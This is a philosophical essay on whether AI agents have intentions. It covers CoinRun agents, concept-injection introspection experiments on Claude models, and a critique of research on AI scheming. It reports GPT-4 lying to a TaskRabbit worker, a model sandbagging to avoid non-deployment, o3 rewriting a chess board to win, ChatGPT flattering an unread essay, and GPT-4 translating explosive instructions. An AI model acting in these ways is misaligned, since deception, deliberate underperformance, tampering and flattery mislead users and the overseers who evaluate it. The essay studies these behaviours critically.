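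The definition also clearly implies that the company chairman doesn't intend the environmental harm, because he would still start the programme for the profit if the harm were going to happen anyway. Its treatment of Davidson's climber is less satisfying. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that he did not let go intentionally, because he had no alternative at that moment. This is right, but whoever builds the model has to decide that he had no alternative, so the definition doesn't explain how a loss of grip differs from a choice, which is what causal theorists were trying to explain.

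Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the main idea of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition but find two faults in its requirement that an intended result be the best one possible. Consider an app that recommends videos and earns more the longer people watch. It can get a user to watch for an hour, but occasionally someone falls asleep and the app plays all night, which is the best result for the app. Under the definition, the app intends people to watch all night, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend them to watch for an hour, which is the reason it chooses the videos it does.

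Ward and colleagues correct this by asking about particular results in particular circumstances. They also apply the definition to a whole policy instead of a single act. Call the agent's policy π and some other policy that it could have followed π′. Let Y be a set of outcomes and W a set of circumstances. Now suppose that, in those circumstances, the outcomes in Y were guaranteed to turn out as they would have under π. With EU for expected utility, the main condition is:

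EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y guaranteed in W)

In words, the alternative policy would be at least as good for the agent if the agent got those results anyway. There must also be no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances that would make this true. This requirement excludes side effects and lucky results that the agent did nothing to produce. If Y and W meet these conditions, the results in Y are part of the agent's reason for choosing π, and the agent intends them.

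Using the formula requires knowing the agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the test for observers who don't know it. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended that outcome.

### Testing the coin and the wall

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to CoinRun. If the original agent had been crossing the level to get the coin, putting the coin directly in front of it should have removed its reason to go further. The agent would still have gone to the end, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places does change course for a nearby coin, so they conclude that this agent did intend to get it.

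Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, not always directly in front of the figure, but this doesn't affect the argument much. A bigger problem is that a nearby coin isn't guaranteed to be collected. A man walking to the shop for milk may turn back if he finds a bottle on the pavement, but he still has to pick it up. A stricter test would award the 10 points at the start and let the level continue. Even the agent that goes to coins would probably carry on as usual, because it sees only the screen and couldn't tell that it already had the points. The test works only if the agent can take into account that the points are already secured.

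The agent might also have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level, since the figure always ended up beside it in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The figure reached it 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. An agent that aimed to touch the wall should have stopped or come back, so this is good evidence that the agent had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

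It is harder to tell whether the agent intended to get further to the right. Imagine a level with a conveyor belt that carries the figure to the far end whichever buttons the agent presses. If the agent stopped pressing "right", that would suggest it had been pressing the button to get there. If it kept pressing, we would find no such intention by this test, and might call its behaviour a habit. As with the free points, though, the agent might have failed to recognise what the belt was doing.

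Another difficulty is that only training can change the agent's policy, the rule the network uses to turn pictures into actions. Moving the coin gives the trained network new pictures and may change what it does, but not the rule. If every level awarded the 10 points automatically, training would no longer favour policies that cross the level. The behavioural test would then find that the training procedure and the network, taken together as one agent, "intended" to get the points. The test gives a different result for the trained network alone. Ward and colleagues are interested in the trained agent, so for CoinRun they have to count a change in its behaviour as a change in its policy.

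### Testing a video recommender

Ward and colleagues' main example is a program that recommends videos to keep people watching. Each user prefers either comedy or drama. The program can show comedy, drama or something addictive, and people watch if the video is addictive or matches their preference. The program therefore does equally well by showing everyone addictive videos or by showing each user the genre they prefer.

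Suppose a video program has ten users. Four like comedy, four like drama and two fall asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. If the program shows addictive videos, it gets ten views. If it always shows the wrong kind of video, it gets only the two sleepers' views. But if the eight users who are awake were guaranteed to watch anyway, the second policy would also get ten views, and the program would do equally well with either. Guaranteeing only seven of them would not be enough, and guaranteeing the sleepers would add nothing, since they count as watching under both policies. On Ward and colleagues' definition, a program that shows the addictive videos therefore intends the eight to watch, but not the sleepers.

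This result depends on which alternative policy we use for comparison. If we compare the addictive policy only with the policy of showing people what they like, both already get ten views, so we don't have to guarantee anything to make them equal. Under the definition, the program then doesn't intend to make people watch. This makes sense if the question is why the program chose addictive videos over good ones, since keeping people watching was no reason to prefer them. But it means that whether a program has an intention can depend on which alternatives the person studying it chooses.

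Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has the same feature, and they illustrate it with a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress her. People understand such comparisons easily because they usually know which options the man considered, but a recommender may not have evaluated any alternatives.

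### What the test takes for granted

In the recommender example, Ward and colleagues stipulate that the program values watching. Stipulating that the CoinRun agent values coins would give the wrong answer, because the agent moved to the right even though the designers gave points for coins. A part of the network called the critic might seem a better guide to what the agent values. The critic estimates how many points the agent can expect from its current situation, and during training these estimates help adjust the actor, the part that chooses the moves.

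Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 pictures from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no noticeable difference. With the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the figure was just to the left of the wall, yet the actor moved the figure through to the other side. If the critic's estimates were the agent's preferences, then the agent acted against its preferences every time it reached the wall. We could instead infer its preferences from its movements, but then we couldn't use those preferences to explain the movements.

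The behavioural test gives the same answers as the formula only for an ideal agent, one that would choose the best policy whatever changed in its environment and would change its policy only to gain something. The observer also needs to describe the environment as the agent represents it. Ward and colleagues show how the test can fail, using an example with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Its behaviour changed when the outcome was guaranteed, so a simple reading of the test implies that it had intended to teach him to make explosives.

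Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, much as Chisholm's nephew didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle. The added sentence may instead have changed how GPT-4 balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. The same problem could arise in CoinRun, since a level with the coin in an unusual place is easier to complete but also looks different.

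Thermostats show how weak the behavioural test is by itself. If the sun keeps a room warm, the thermostat leaves the heating off, so the test implies that when it did heat the room, it did so in order to warm it. Ward and colleagues accept that their test covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate for systems that we can better describe as rational agents. This is reasonable, but it means that we have to judge how far a system is a rational agent before we can trust the test's results about its intentions.

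### Seeing the coin without going to it

Perhaps the CoinRun agent noticed the coin but did not pursue it, which would resemble attention without intention. Langosco and colleagues mapped how much the critic's estimate would change with a small change to each part of the picture. The end wall affected the estimate at least as much as the coin did. The coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws affected it only in some pictures. The researchers warn that these maps are hard to interpret, and that the coin may still have had some influence. The maps also describe the critic, so they don't show what the actor responded to.

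Other experiments show which features can guide an agent's movements. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour. The two groups used different objects and training, so there may be no general rule. But the results show that an agent may not pick out an object by the feature its designers had in mind.

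On Wu's account, the CoinRun agent attends to the coin only if the coin guides a response, not merely if it affects something inside the agent. A coin that slightly changes the critic's estimate but has no effect on the figure's movements is more like light falling on a cell in the retina. The buzzsaws are a better example, because the agent has to use a buzzsaw's position to time the jump that avoids it. In Wu's sense, the agent selects the buzzsaw for action, although reaching the buzzsaw is not its goal. This resembles attention in one respect, but Wu is describing how a person attends, and a network that uses part of a picture may or may not be doing the same thing.

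Running past the coin also isn't a slip. The man who poured juice on his cereal had intended to pour milk, so he made a mistake by his own standard. The agent's designers intended it to get the coin, but there is no evidence that the agent ever intended to get it.

### Function, prediction and commitment

One view is that training gives an agent a function but not an intention. Hearts pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive, but nobody thinks a heart intends to pump. Similarly, training kept the CoinRun policy because it led to coins, so getting coins is the policy's function, and the policy often fails to perform that function in the test levels. This explains why the policy exists and what is wrong with its behaviour without assuming that the policy tries to do anything.

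Language models can also be described this way. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a writer who sent ChatGPT a link to one of her essays. ChatGPT called the essay "stunning" without having retrieved it. Developers train chatbots to produce answers that human raters are likely to prefer, and raters often like agreement and praise. This training can explain the flattery without assuming that the chatbot wanted to flatter her. Stone and Stojnić hold that a chatbot's sentences can have their ordinary meaning even if the chatbot has no intentions at all.

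The view is right that a history of selection is not an intention, but a product of selection can still have intentions, as people do. A man eating dinner has an appetite because eating helped his ancestors survive and have children. He intends to eat, though not to have children. The CoinRun agent might similarly have an intention that differs from its function, so we still have to look at how it works now.

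Another view is that an agent has whatever intentions best predict its behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks this is the most effective way to predict and explain what some systems do. The description "it is trying to get to the right" predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour in thousands of levels with different obstacles, whereas a list of button presses from one level would be useless in the next.

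Brown and Young provide better evidence that an agent's goals can help predict what it does. They gave 108 agents choices between pairs of objects, many of which the agents had never seen. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a single score, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in the remaining pairs. The scores correctly identified the object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of those pairs. The agents had trained with one goal object at a time, so nothing in their training required their choices between two objects to be consistent. If their choices had been erratic, describing the agents as having preferences would have been much less useful.

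Langosco and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation by comparing how likely a path through a grid would be for an agent heading to some square and for a "device", a simple rule that reacts to whatever is directly in front of it. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led reliably to the wrong square, and about 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random after the starting point had changed. They generated these paths themselves to imitate the two kinds of failure, so the calculation isn't direct evidence about the CoinRun network.

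The result also depends on what counts as a device. A rule based only on the next square will have trouble reaching a distant one, but a slightly better rule, such as "press right and jump over anything in the way", might predict the CoinRun agent as well as any goal does. If so, we can't tell from the predictive view whether the agent intends to go right or merely has a complicated reflex. Freire and colleagues also mention an experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people saw pursuit, conflict and fear in the movements of simple geometric shapes. Predictive success is better evidence of goals than that impression, but people may stop looking for a simpler rule once they have explained the behavior by goals.

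Bratman holds a stricter view, that intention requires planning and commitment. The CoinRun network chose each move from a single picture, with no memory of earlier ones, so it could not decide at the start of a level to go to the far end and then carry out that decision. It therefore had neither a prior intention nor a virtual one, since a virtual intention has to come from an earlier decision. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals set by people without human-like intentions, and the term fits this agent well.

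Ward and colleagues reply that an agent's policy already commits it to what it will do later. But a person committed to a plan can reconsider it, and knows roughly what would change her mind. The CoinRun agent moves right because of parameters that nothing in the game can change, which is more like being built to move right than having decided to.

Searle's pacing man paces on purpose without having planned to, so the lack of a plan doesn't prove that the CoinRun agent has no intention in action. But the man can notice that he is pacing, decide that it isn't helping, and sit down. The agent can act differently only if the game image changes, and even then it is following the same policy.

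## Asking people and a language model whether they meant to do it

The CoinRun agent can't say whether it meant to run past the coin, but people can usually answer such questions about their own actions, and language models produce answers too. An answer is good evidence of an intention only if it depends on the intention, and not just on what an onlooker could see. Researchers have tested this in people and in models by changing something before or after the act and checking whether the answer changes.

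### Timing an intention with a clock

In 1983, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to watch a spot circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds and to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it. After each movement, people said where the spot had been when they first became aware of intending to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, and a sensor on the arm recorded when the muscle contracted.

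*Free Will and Neuroscience* (Lavazza, 2016) reviews Libet's experiments on intention and movement. When people had not planned a movement in advance, a slow electrical signal called the readiness potential began to build up about 550 milliseconds before it. The intention they reported came about 350 milliseconds after the signal began, or 200 milliseconds before they moved. Libet took this to mean that the brain starts the act before the person is aware of intending it. Other researchers have since argued that the build-up may reflect random fluctuations in background activity instead of a decision.

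Libet's argument requires the reported times to be accurate. It also concerns only a small part of what his volunteers intended. Before the first trial, they had agreed to flex their wrists, so they already had what Searle calls a prior intention, and they timed only the urge to flex at that moment.

In 2004, Hakwan Lau and colleagues scanned people's brains while they did Libet's task. In one condition, people attended to their intention to move and reported when it arose. In the other, they did the same for the movement. Attending to the intention increased activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, a region towards the front of the brain that helps to prepare movements. When the group analysed the scans again in 2006, they found that people with a larger increase tended to report earlier intentions. This is a correlation between people, so it doesn't prove that attention changed the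 reports. It is still a concern, because Libet's task requires people to attend to their intention much more closely than usual.

Lau's group later tried to change the reports directly. They used a magnetic coil to send a pulse into the same region 200 milliseconds after the person had moved. According to Lavazza, people then reported a slightly earlier intention than they otherwise would have. The pulse came too late to affect the intention that produced the movement, so it must have affected how people later judged when they had formed that intention.

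William Banks and Eve Isham had volunteers press a button whenever they wanted, and played a beep between 5 and 60 milliseconds after each press. People did not notice the delay, but the later the beep came, the later they said they had formed the intention to press. At every delay except the shortest, the time they gave was after their muscles had begun to move. In a second experiment, people watched their own hand on a video screen, and delaying the picture by 120 milliseconds made them date their decision 44 milliseconds later. Banks and Isham concluded that people largely infer when they decided from when they seem to have acted.

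Even the design of the clock affects the answers, as Ivanof, Terhune and colleagues (2022) found in *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness*. They had 25 people press a key at will and report when they first felt the urge. When the clock hand went round in 1.28 seconds instead of 2.56, people placed the urge closer to the key press (Cohen's d = 0.95, a large effect by the usual rule of thumb). They also placed it earlier on a clock marked every 30 minutes than on one marked every five minutes (d = 0.52) or one with no marks (d = 0.41). The pandemic stopped the study before it reached its planned 40 participants, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. But marks on a dial seem unlikely to change how long before a key press an intention arises.

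All this suggests that people work out the time of an intention from several clues, some of which come after the act. But their reports do have some connection with what the brain does before a movement. Lavazza describes a study by Fried and colleagues, who recorded from single neurons in 12 people as they moved a finger at will. From 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, they could predict a coming decision with more than 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the reported time. Some patients with damage to the parietal cortex, where Snyder's group found plans to look and reach in monkeys, report an intention only as the movement begins.

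A person can also be wrong about when she decided to press a button but right that she pressed it on purpose. An experiment by Simone Kühn and Marcel Brass is more relevant to whether people know what they decided. People had to press a button as fast as they could when a letter appeared. Sometimes a second signal followed, which meant either that they had to stop or that they had to choose whether to press. If they pressed after the signal to choose, they had to say whether they had decided to press or had failed to stop in time. Their reaction times suggest that some of the presses they called decisions were failures to stop.

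Even those presses were not accidents, since the people had set out to press the button when they saw the letter. Their mistake was to report a second decision they had never made. These experiments show that a sincere and confident account of a decision can draw on evidence from after the act, but they don't show that people are often wrong about whether they did something on purpose.

### What "attention" means in a transformer

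Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that relies on a calculation called attention. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called activations, which change from layer to layer. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another.

At each layer, the network multiplies a token's activations by numbers fixed in training to produce three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of the current token with the key of every token it can draw on. The better the match, the more of that token's value it brings in. When a model is writing text, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues gave the formula in 2017, in a paper called *Attention Is All You Need*:

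Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. QKᵀ scores each query against each key by multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding up the results. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing just because the keys are long. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V averages the values using those weights.

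Suppose a model is processing the last word of "The kettle whistled". In this example with invented numbers, the query for "whistled" is (2, 0, 2, 0). Each key has four numbers, so √d is 2.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| kettle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
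| whistled | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |

The weighted average of the values is (6.74, 2.54). Most of it comes from "kettle", so the activations at "whistled" now include information about what whistled. Each layer does many such calculations side by side, in units called heads, and each head has its own way of making queries, keys and values.

A language model's attention resembles human attention in some respects. Within one head, more weight on "kettle" means less for the other words, much as listening to one voice leaves less attention for another. But other heads can put most of their weight on other words at the same time, so the model as a whole doesn't have to neglect one word to process another. By contrast, Cherry's listeners could repeat one stream of speech but report little of the other.

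Human and transformer attention are more alike in how a task controls them. An experimenter directs a person's attention with instructions. An instruction in a prompt likewise changes the queries that a transformer computes afterwards, and so changes which words get the most weight. For example, colour words in a story can get more weight when the instruction is to list the colours than when it is to list the names.

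Attention is less closely tied to action in a transformer than in a person. On Wu's account, a person attends to something only if it guides a response. A large attention weight in a transformer means only that information has moved from one position to another, and later layers may not use it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told one of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.1, to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums. A pattern that stood for aquariums grew stronger in the later part of the network, probably because attention heads had carried it there. By the last layer it had faded to its ordinary level, so it had practically no effect on the words the model produced.

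We therefore can't tell from the weights in an attention head what a model is responding to, let alone what it is trying to do. To find out whether it has anything like an intention, we need to look at what its activations lead it to produce.

### Planting a word in the model's reply

The same paper, which first appeared online in October 2025, describes an experiment on whether a model can tell what it meant to say. The experiment uses concept injection, adding a pattern that stands for a chosen concept to a model's activations. To get the pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. He could add the resulting list of numbers at any layer and any position in the text, and multiply it to make the injection stronger.

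The experiment also uses prefilling, in which a user writes the beginning of a model's reply. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall. He prefilled its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically answered that the word was an accident, which was true in the sense that they had not produced it.

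Lindsey next injected the pattern for bread at the positions of the sentence, before the planted word. Opus 4.1 then answered that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. In one case, it then withdrew the reason as too strange.

To measure this, Lindsey used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a planted word, and injected the word's pattern at many layers and five strengths. He used Claude Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model, to classify whether each answer, cut off at 20 tokens, claimed the word was intended. Lindsey's "apology rate" is the share of answers that disowned the word. He also ran two controls. In one, he injected the pattern for a random other word, and in the other, he injected the right pattern too late, at the question about whether the model had meant the word.

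| Injected concept | Where Lindsey injected it | What Opus 4.1 did |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | Usually disowned the planted word |
| The planted word | The sentence, before the planted word | Disowned it significantly less often at some layers |
| A random other word | The sentence, before the planted word | Disowned it more often than with the matching concept |
| The planted word | The question, after the planted word | Showed no similar drop in disowning it |

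Lindsey plots the apology rates across layers and strengths but gives no single percentage for the drop. The figure of about 20% often cited in discussions of the paper comes from a different test, in which a model has to notice and name an injected concept.

Of the models Lindsey tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 had the largest drops, and many others had smaller ones. He cautiously compared each model's rate with the lower of two baselines, the rate without injection and the rate with a random word. But he reported only each model's largest drop across all layers and strengths. With only 50 trials, a true rate of 80% can easily come out between about 70% and 90%, so the largest of many results would probably show some drop even if injection did nothing. The small drops in the weaker models may therefore mean little. The result for Opus 4.1 is stronger, because the drop appeared over a range of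 neighbouring layers and was absent when the injection came late.

### An earlier intention, or a word that fits?

A model can call "bread" an accident without looking at any earlier state. Anyone reading the conversation would guess the same, since bread has nothing to do with a crooked painting. Lindsey adds that developers train Claude models to resist having words put in their mouths.

The effect of the injection is harder to explain. The text of the conversation up to the final answer is the same with and without it, yet the model's answer changes. Injecting a random concept did not work as well as injecting the right one, so the injection does not just make the model more agreeable. Injecting "bread" late did not work either, so the model did not accept the word merely because the concept was active while it answered. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence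 correctly, so the injection had not overwritten what it read.

Suárez objected that a distracted cleric, asked whether he means to pray, may work out his answer on the spot, but he had no experimental control to test this. Lindsey was able to change a language model's earlier state while keeping the text and the question the same. The model's answer changed, so it was not working out the answer from the visible text alone.

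Lindsey proposes that the model refers back to an earlier intention. Before it writes each word, a language model computes how likely every possible word is to come next. These predictions normally determine what it writes in its own replies, and Lindsey calls them its prior "intentions". When someone asks about the planted word, an attention head could compare that word, represented by the query, with the word the model was going to write, represented by the key. Injecting bread would make the key match the query, as "kettle" matched the query in the earlier example. Lindsey offers this as a possible mechanism and has not identified the head or heads responsible.

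A simpler possibility is that the model checks whether the word fits the sentence. The injection may have changed the model's representation of the sentence so that it was partly about bread. When asked later whether "bread" was an accident, the model could work out again what word the sentence suggests and find that "bread" fits. It wouldn't need a record of what it had intended to say. Lindsey recognises a range of possibilities between working out the answer again and looking up an earlier intention. Copying the sentence correctly doesn't show which is right, because a model could copy every word and still associate the sentence with bread.

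Another of Lindsey's tests makes the simplest version of the intention reading harder to accept. He used the same request for a word and the same kind of injection, but let the model write its own answer. All the models named the injected concept at rates well above chance. To that extent the pattern behaves like an intention, because it leads the model to say the word. But in Opus 4.1 this worked best when Lindsey injected the pattern about two thirds of the way through the network, whereas the planted-word effect peaked just past halfway. Injection at the two-thirds layer did not make the model accept a planted word.

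If the model judged whether it meant to say something by checking what it had been about to say, anything that changed what it was about to say should also have changed its judgment. Perhaps it checks something like an early draft in the middle layers, which an injection at a later layer can't alter. That would be consistent with both results, but the draft would not be the model's final plan for its reply.

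### What the follow-up studies tested

Most of the follow-up work in 2026 concerns Lindsey's other test, in which he told a model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. This test involves no planted reply and no question about whether the model meant to do something.

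*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the detection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer for each result, the model Qwen3-235B reported an injection on 53.9% of coherent trials but named the right concept on only 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. In one variation, they planted the injected word in the model's reply, but they asked only about injection, not whether the model had meant to say the word.

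Their explanation can't account for Lindsey's planted-word experiment. A mechanism that detected only that something was odd would respond as much to a random concept as to the matching one, but the matching one had a greater effect. If both findings are right, the two tests probably depend on different mechanisms. This fits Lindsey's finding that the tests work best at different layers, though the two papers used different models.

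In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how models detect injected concepts, mainly in the open model Gemma 3 27B. They found that an injection activates features in the layers soon after it, and that these suppress features in later layers that otherwise make the model answer "No". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. Removing a pattern of activity linked to refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

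Macar and colleagues also studied detection, but their result suggests caution about the planted word. A model's "No" can be a default from training rather than a report that it found nothing. "It was an accident" could be a similar default. If so, the matching injection would remove that default rather than give the model access to an intention.

Lindsey's explanation also requires traces of an earlier state to survive until someone asks about it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence that they can. The researchers injected a concept early in a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it. By default, the injection made almost no difference to the model's answers. When the prompt included an explanation of how a model might have access to such traces, the model reported an injection in 39.9% of cases, compared with 0.8% when nothing had been injected.

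Even the detection result is disputed for open models. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a small test with two concepts that failed to find the ability in one of the two models Lederman and Mahowald had used. Lederman and Mahowald themselves warn that the wording of the question matters a great deal. At one setting, injections led Qwen to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

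Two studies come closer to the question of whether a model meant what it said. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models Lindsey's question word for word, without injecting anything. On average, the models claimed they had intended 25.3% of the prefilled replies. Asking about tampering instead gave different results.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) asked the open model Llama 3.1 70B to answer a question and then say whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. They used pairs of prompts, such as a request to think of a food and a request to describe haggis. When they began the answer to the first request with "Haggis is", the model usually judged correctly that the beginning was not its own. The probability it gave to that judgment ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics.

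A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier text so that later words can draw on them. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored keys and values of the open request with those of the request about haggis. The probability of the verdict "prefilled" then fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. They also produced the opposite mistake on all eight topics they tried. When the model had chosen a food freely and they swapped in the haggis request, it wrongly judged that somebody else had written the beginning of its answer. The swap worked even after the answer was finished, just before the model gave its verdict.

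This is good evidence that the model compares its answer with something stored at the positions of the request. G. and Lindsey call it a stored intention. But their swap replaced the whole request, not just any plan the model had formed while reading it. A model that checked only whether its answer suited the request would make the same mistakes, because an answer about haggis suits a request to describe haggis and an answer about pizza doesn't. Lindsey's injection is a better test in this respect because it leaves the words of the request unchanged, though it may still change how the model interprets them.

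G. and Lindsey have some independent evidence of a plan. They asked the model 50 times to think of a food, and it chose the same one much more often than the version that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They take this to mean that the model settles on a topic before it writes the first word. But a strong preference for one food would produce the same result even if the model had not settled on it in advance.

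### A match without a cause

Even if Lindsey is right that the model compares the planted word with what it was going to say, its claim to have meant the word would still be mistaken in one way, because the earlier state did not produce the word. Davidson's climber wanted to let go and did, but not on purpose, because his wish caused the movement in the wrong way. In Lindsey's experiment, the earlier state did not cause the word at all, since Lindsey had chosen "bread" and typed it in.

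The model has no better way to tell whether it chose a word. Once a word is in the text, the activations at that word depend only on the text so far and on anything a researcher injects, so they are the same whether the model chose the word or someone else inserted it. The model can estimate how likely it would have been to write the word, but nothing inside it distinguishes a word it chose from a planted word it would very probably have written anyway.

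People have more evidence to use when they move, including the feel of the movement, but Banks and Isham's delayed beep suggests that they also rely partly on inference. A beep played after people pressed a button changed the time at which they said they had intended to press it, but in Opus 4.1, an injection after the planted word did not have the effect that an earlier injection had. This doesn't mean the model's answers are more reliable than people's, since the experiments measured different things and the people in Banks and Isham's experiment really had pressed the button.

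## Signing chimpanzees, AI agents and the evidence for a motive

Observers who judge an agent's intentions from its behaviour can easily see more purpose than is there. This happened in the 1970s, when Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, tried to find out whether a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky could learn to use signs as a language. Hopes were high, as Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) recount in *Lessons from a Chimp*. Another chimpanzee, Washoe, had learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which looked like a phrase she had invented. Terrace hoped that Nim would eventually interpret for him among chimpanzees in the African jungle.

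Terrace documented every exchange between Nim and his trainers. When he reviewed the videos and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, for example by hinting at the answer to a hard question. Nim's signs also lacked the structure of sentences. One famous string of sixteen began "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange". Terrace suggested a simpler explanation, that chimpanzees had learned they would get a food or a game sooner by making a lot of signs for it. After he and his colleagues published these findings in 1979, funders withdrew from research on ape language.

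Nim probably signed on purpose, since he wanted the orange and signing was how he got it. If so, he was intentionally asking for an orange but not composing a sentence, and the early observers were wrong about what he was doing intentionally. Washoe, too, may have signed "water" because she saw water and then "bird" because she saw a bird, and we can't tell from one striking example whether she was combining the two signs.

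### The charge against research on scheming

Summerfield and his co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, think some research on AI "scheming" repeats these mistakes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. They claim that many studies are too weak to settle whether current AI systems scheme, but they don't claim that AI systems can't.

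They object first to anecdotes. In one story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out computers, and told the worker that it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts are not public, so we don't know what other hints the model had, and the researcher may have cued its behaviour much as Nim's trainers cued his.

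A study of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, illustrates the second problem, a lack of proper control conditions. The researchers told a model to give a wrong answer whenever the right one might provide dangerous information. In the control condition, they told it to answer correctly. The model gave more wrong answers under the first instruction, and the researchers warned governments and developers that sandbagging threatens the trustworthiness of safety tests. But we would expect the same result from any model that follows instructions. To find out whether a model fails on purpose for some end of its own, researchers would need to give it something to gain by failing, without telling it to fail, and compare its answers with those it gives when it has nothing to gain.

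The study shows that a model can hide what it knows, which is all its title claims. It is a mistake to treat this ability as a tendency. Another study came closer to testing for a tendency. Its researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model then did worse than it did without this information. Nobody had told it to fail, but the researchers had supplied the goal and left one obvious way to pursue it, so the model may still have been doing what it thought they wanted.

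The third objection is to the use of mental vocabulary. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as "hacks" because an agent making one intentionally "may be trying to confuse the engine". Players also make unexpected moves when they blunder, so this definition assumes the intention that the study was supposed to find. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the claim of hacking for OpenAI's model o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

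The comparison with Nim has limits. Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, are improving fast. AI researchers can also test the effect of hints more easily than Terrace could. His trainers gave hints through gestures and expressions, which he had to find on video afterwards. A language model's hints are mostly in its prompt, so a researcher can delete one and rerun the same scene many times.

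### Two unknowns

If we know a person's beliefs and desires, we can predict what she will do, and if we know what she does and either her beliefs or her desires, we can often work out the other. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses this to explain why intention is hard to establish in language models. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer what it believes from what it does, but we are often unsure of both a language model's desires and its beliefs.

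Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and it then claimed to be Qwen. It was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, and they think the instruction had changed what it believed about itself. In another test, Gemini had to play a secret agent hiding a security breach from the US president. It assured him that his documents were safe, but it wrote the answer as a scene in a story, describing the agent's stiff posture and steady voice. When told to stop roleplaying in tests of this kind, it nearly always identified itself as Google's model. Gemini may have believed what it said in the first case and been writing fiction in the second, so neither is a clear case of trying to deceive anyone.

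Smith and colleagues also describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to form a false belief, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened, much as Nim learned that signing got him oranges. We can't tell which by watching it whine again, but if it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, the second explanation becomes more likely.

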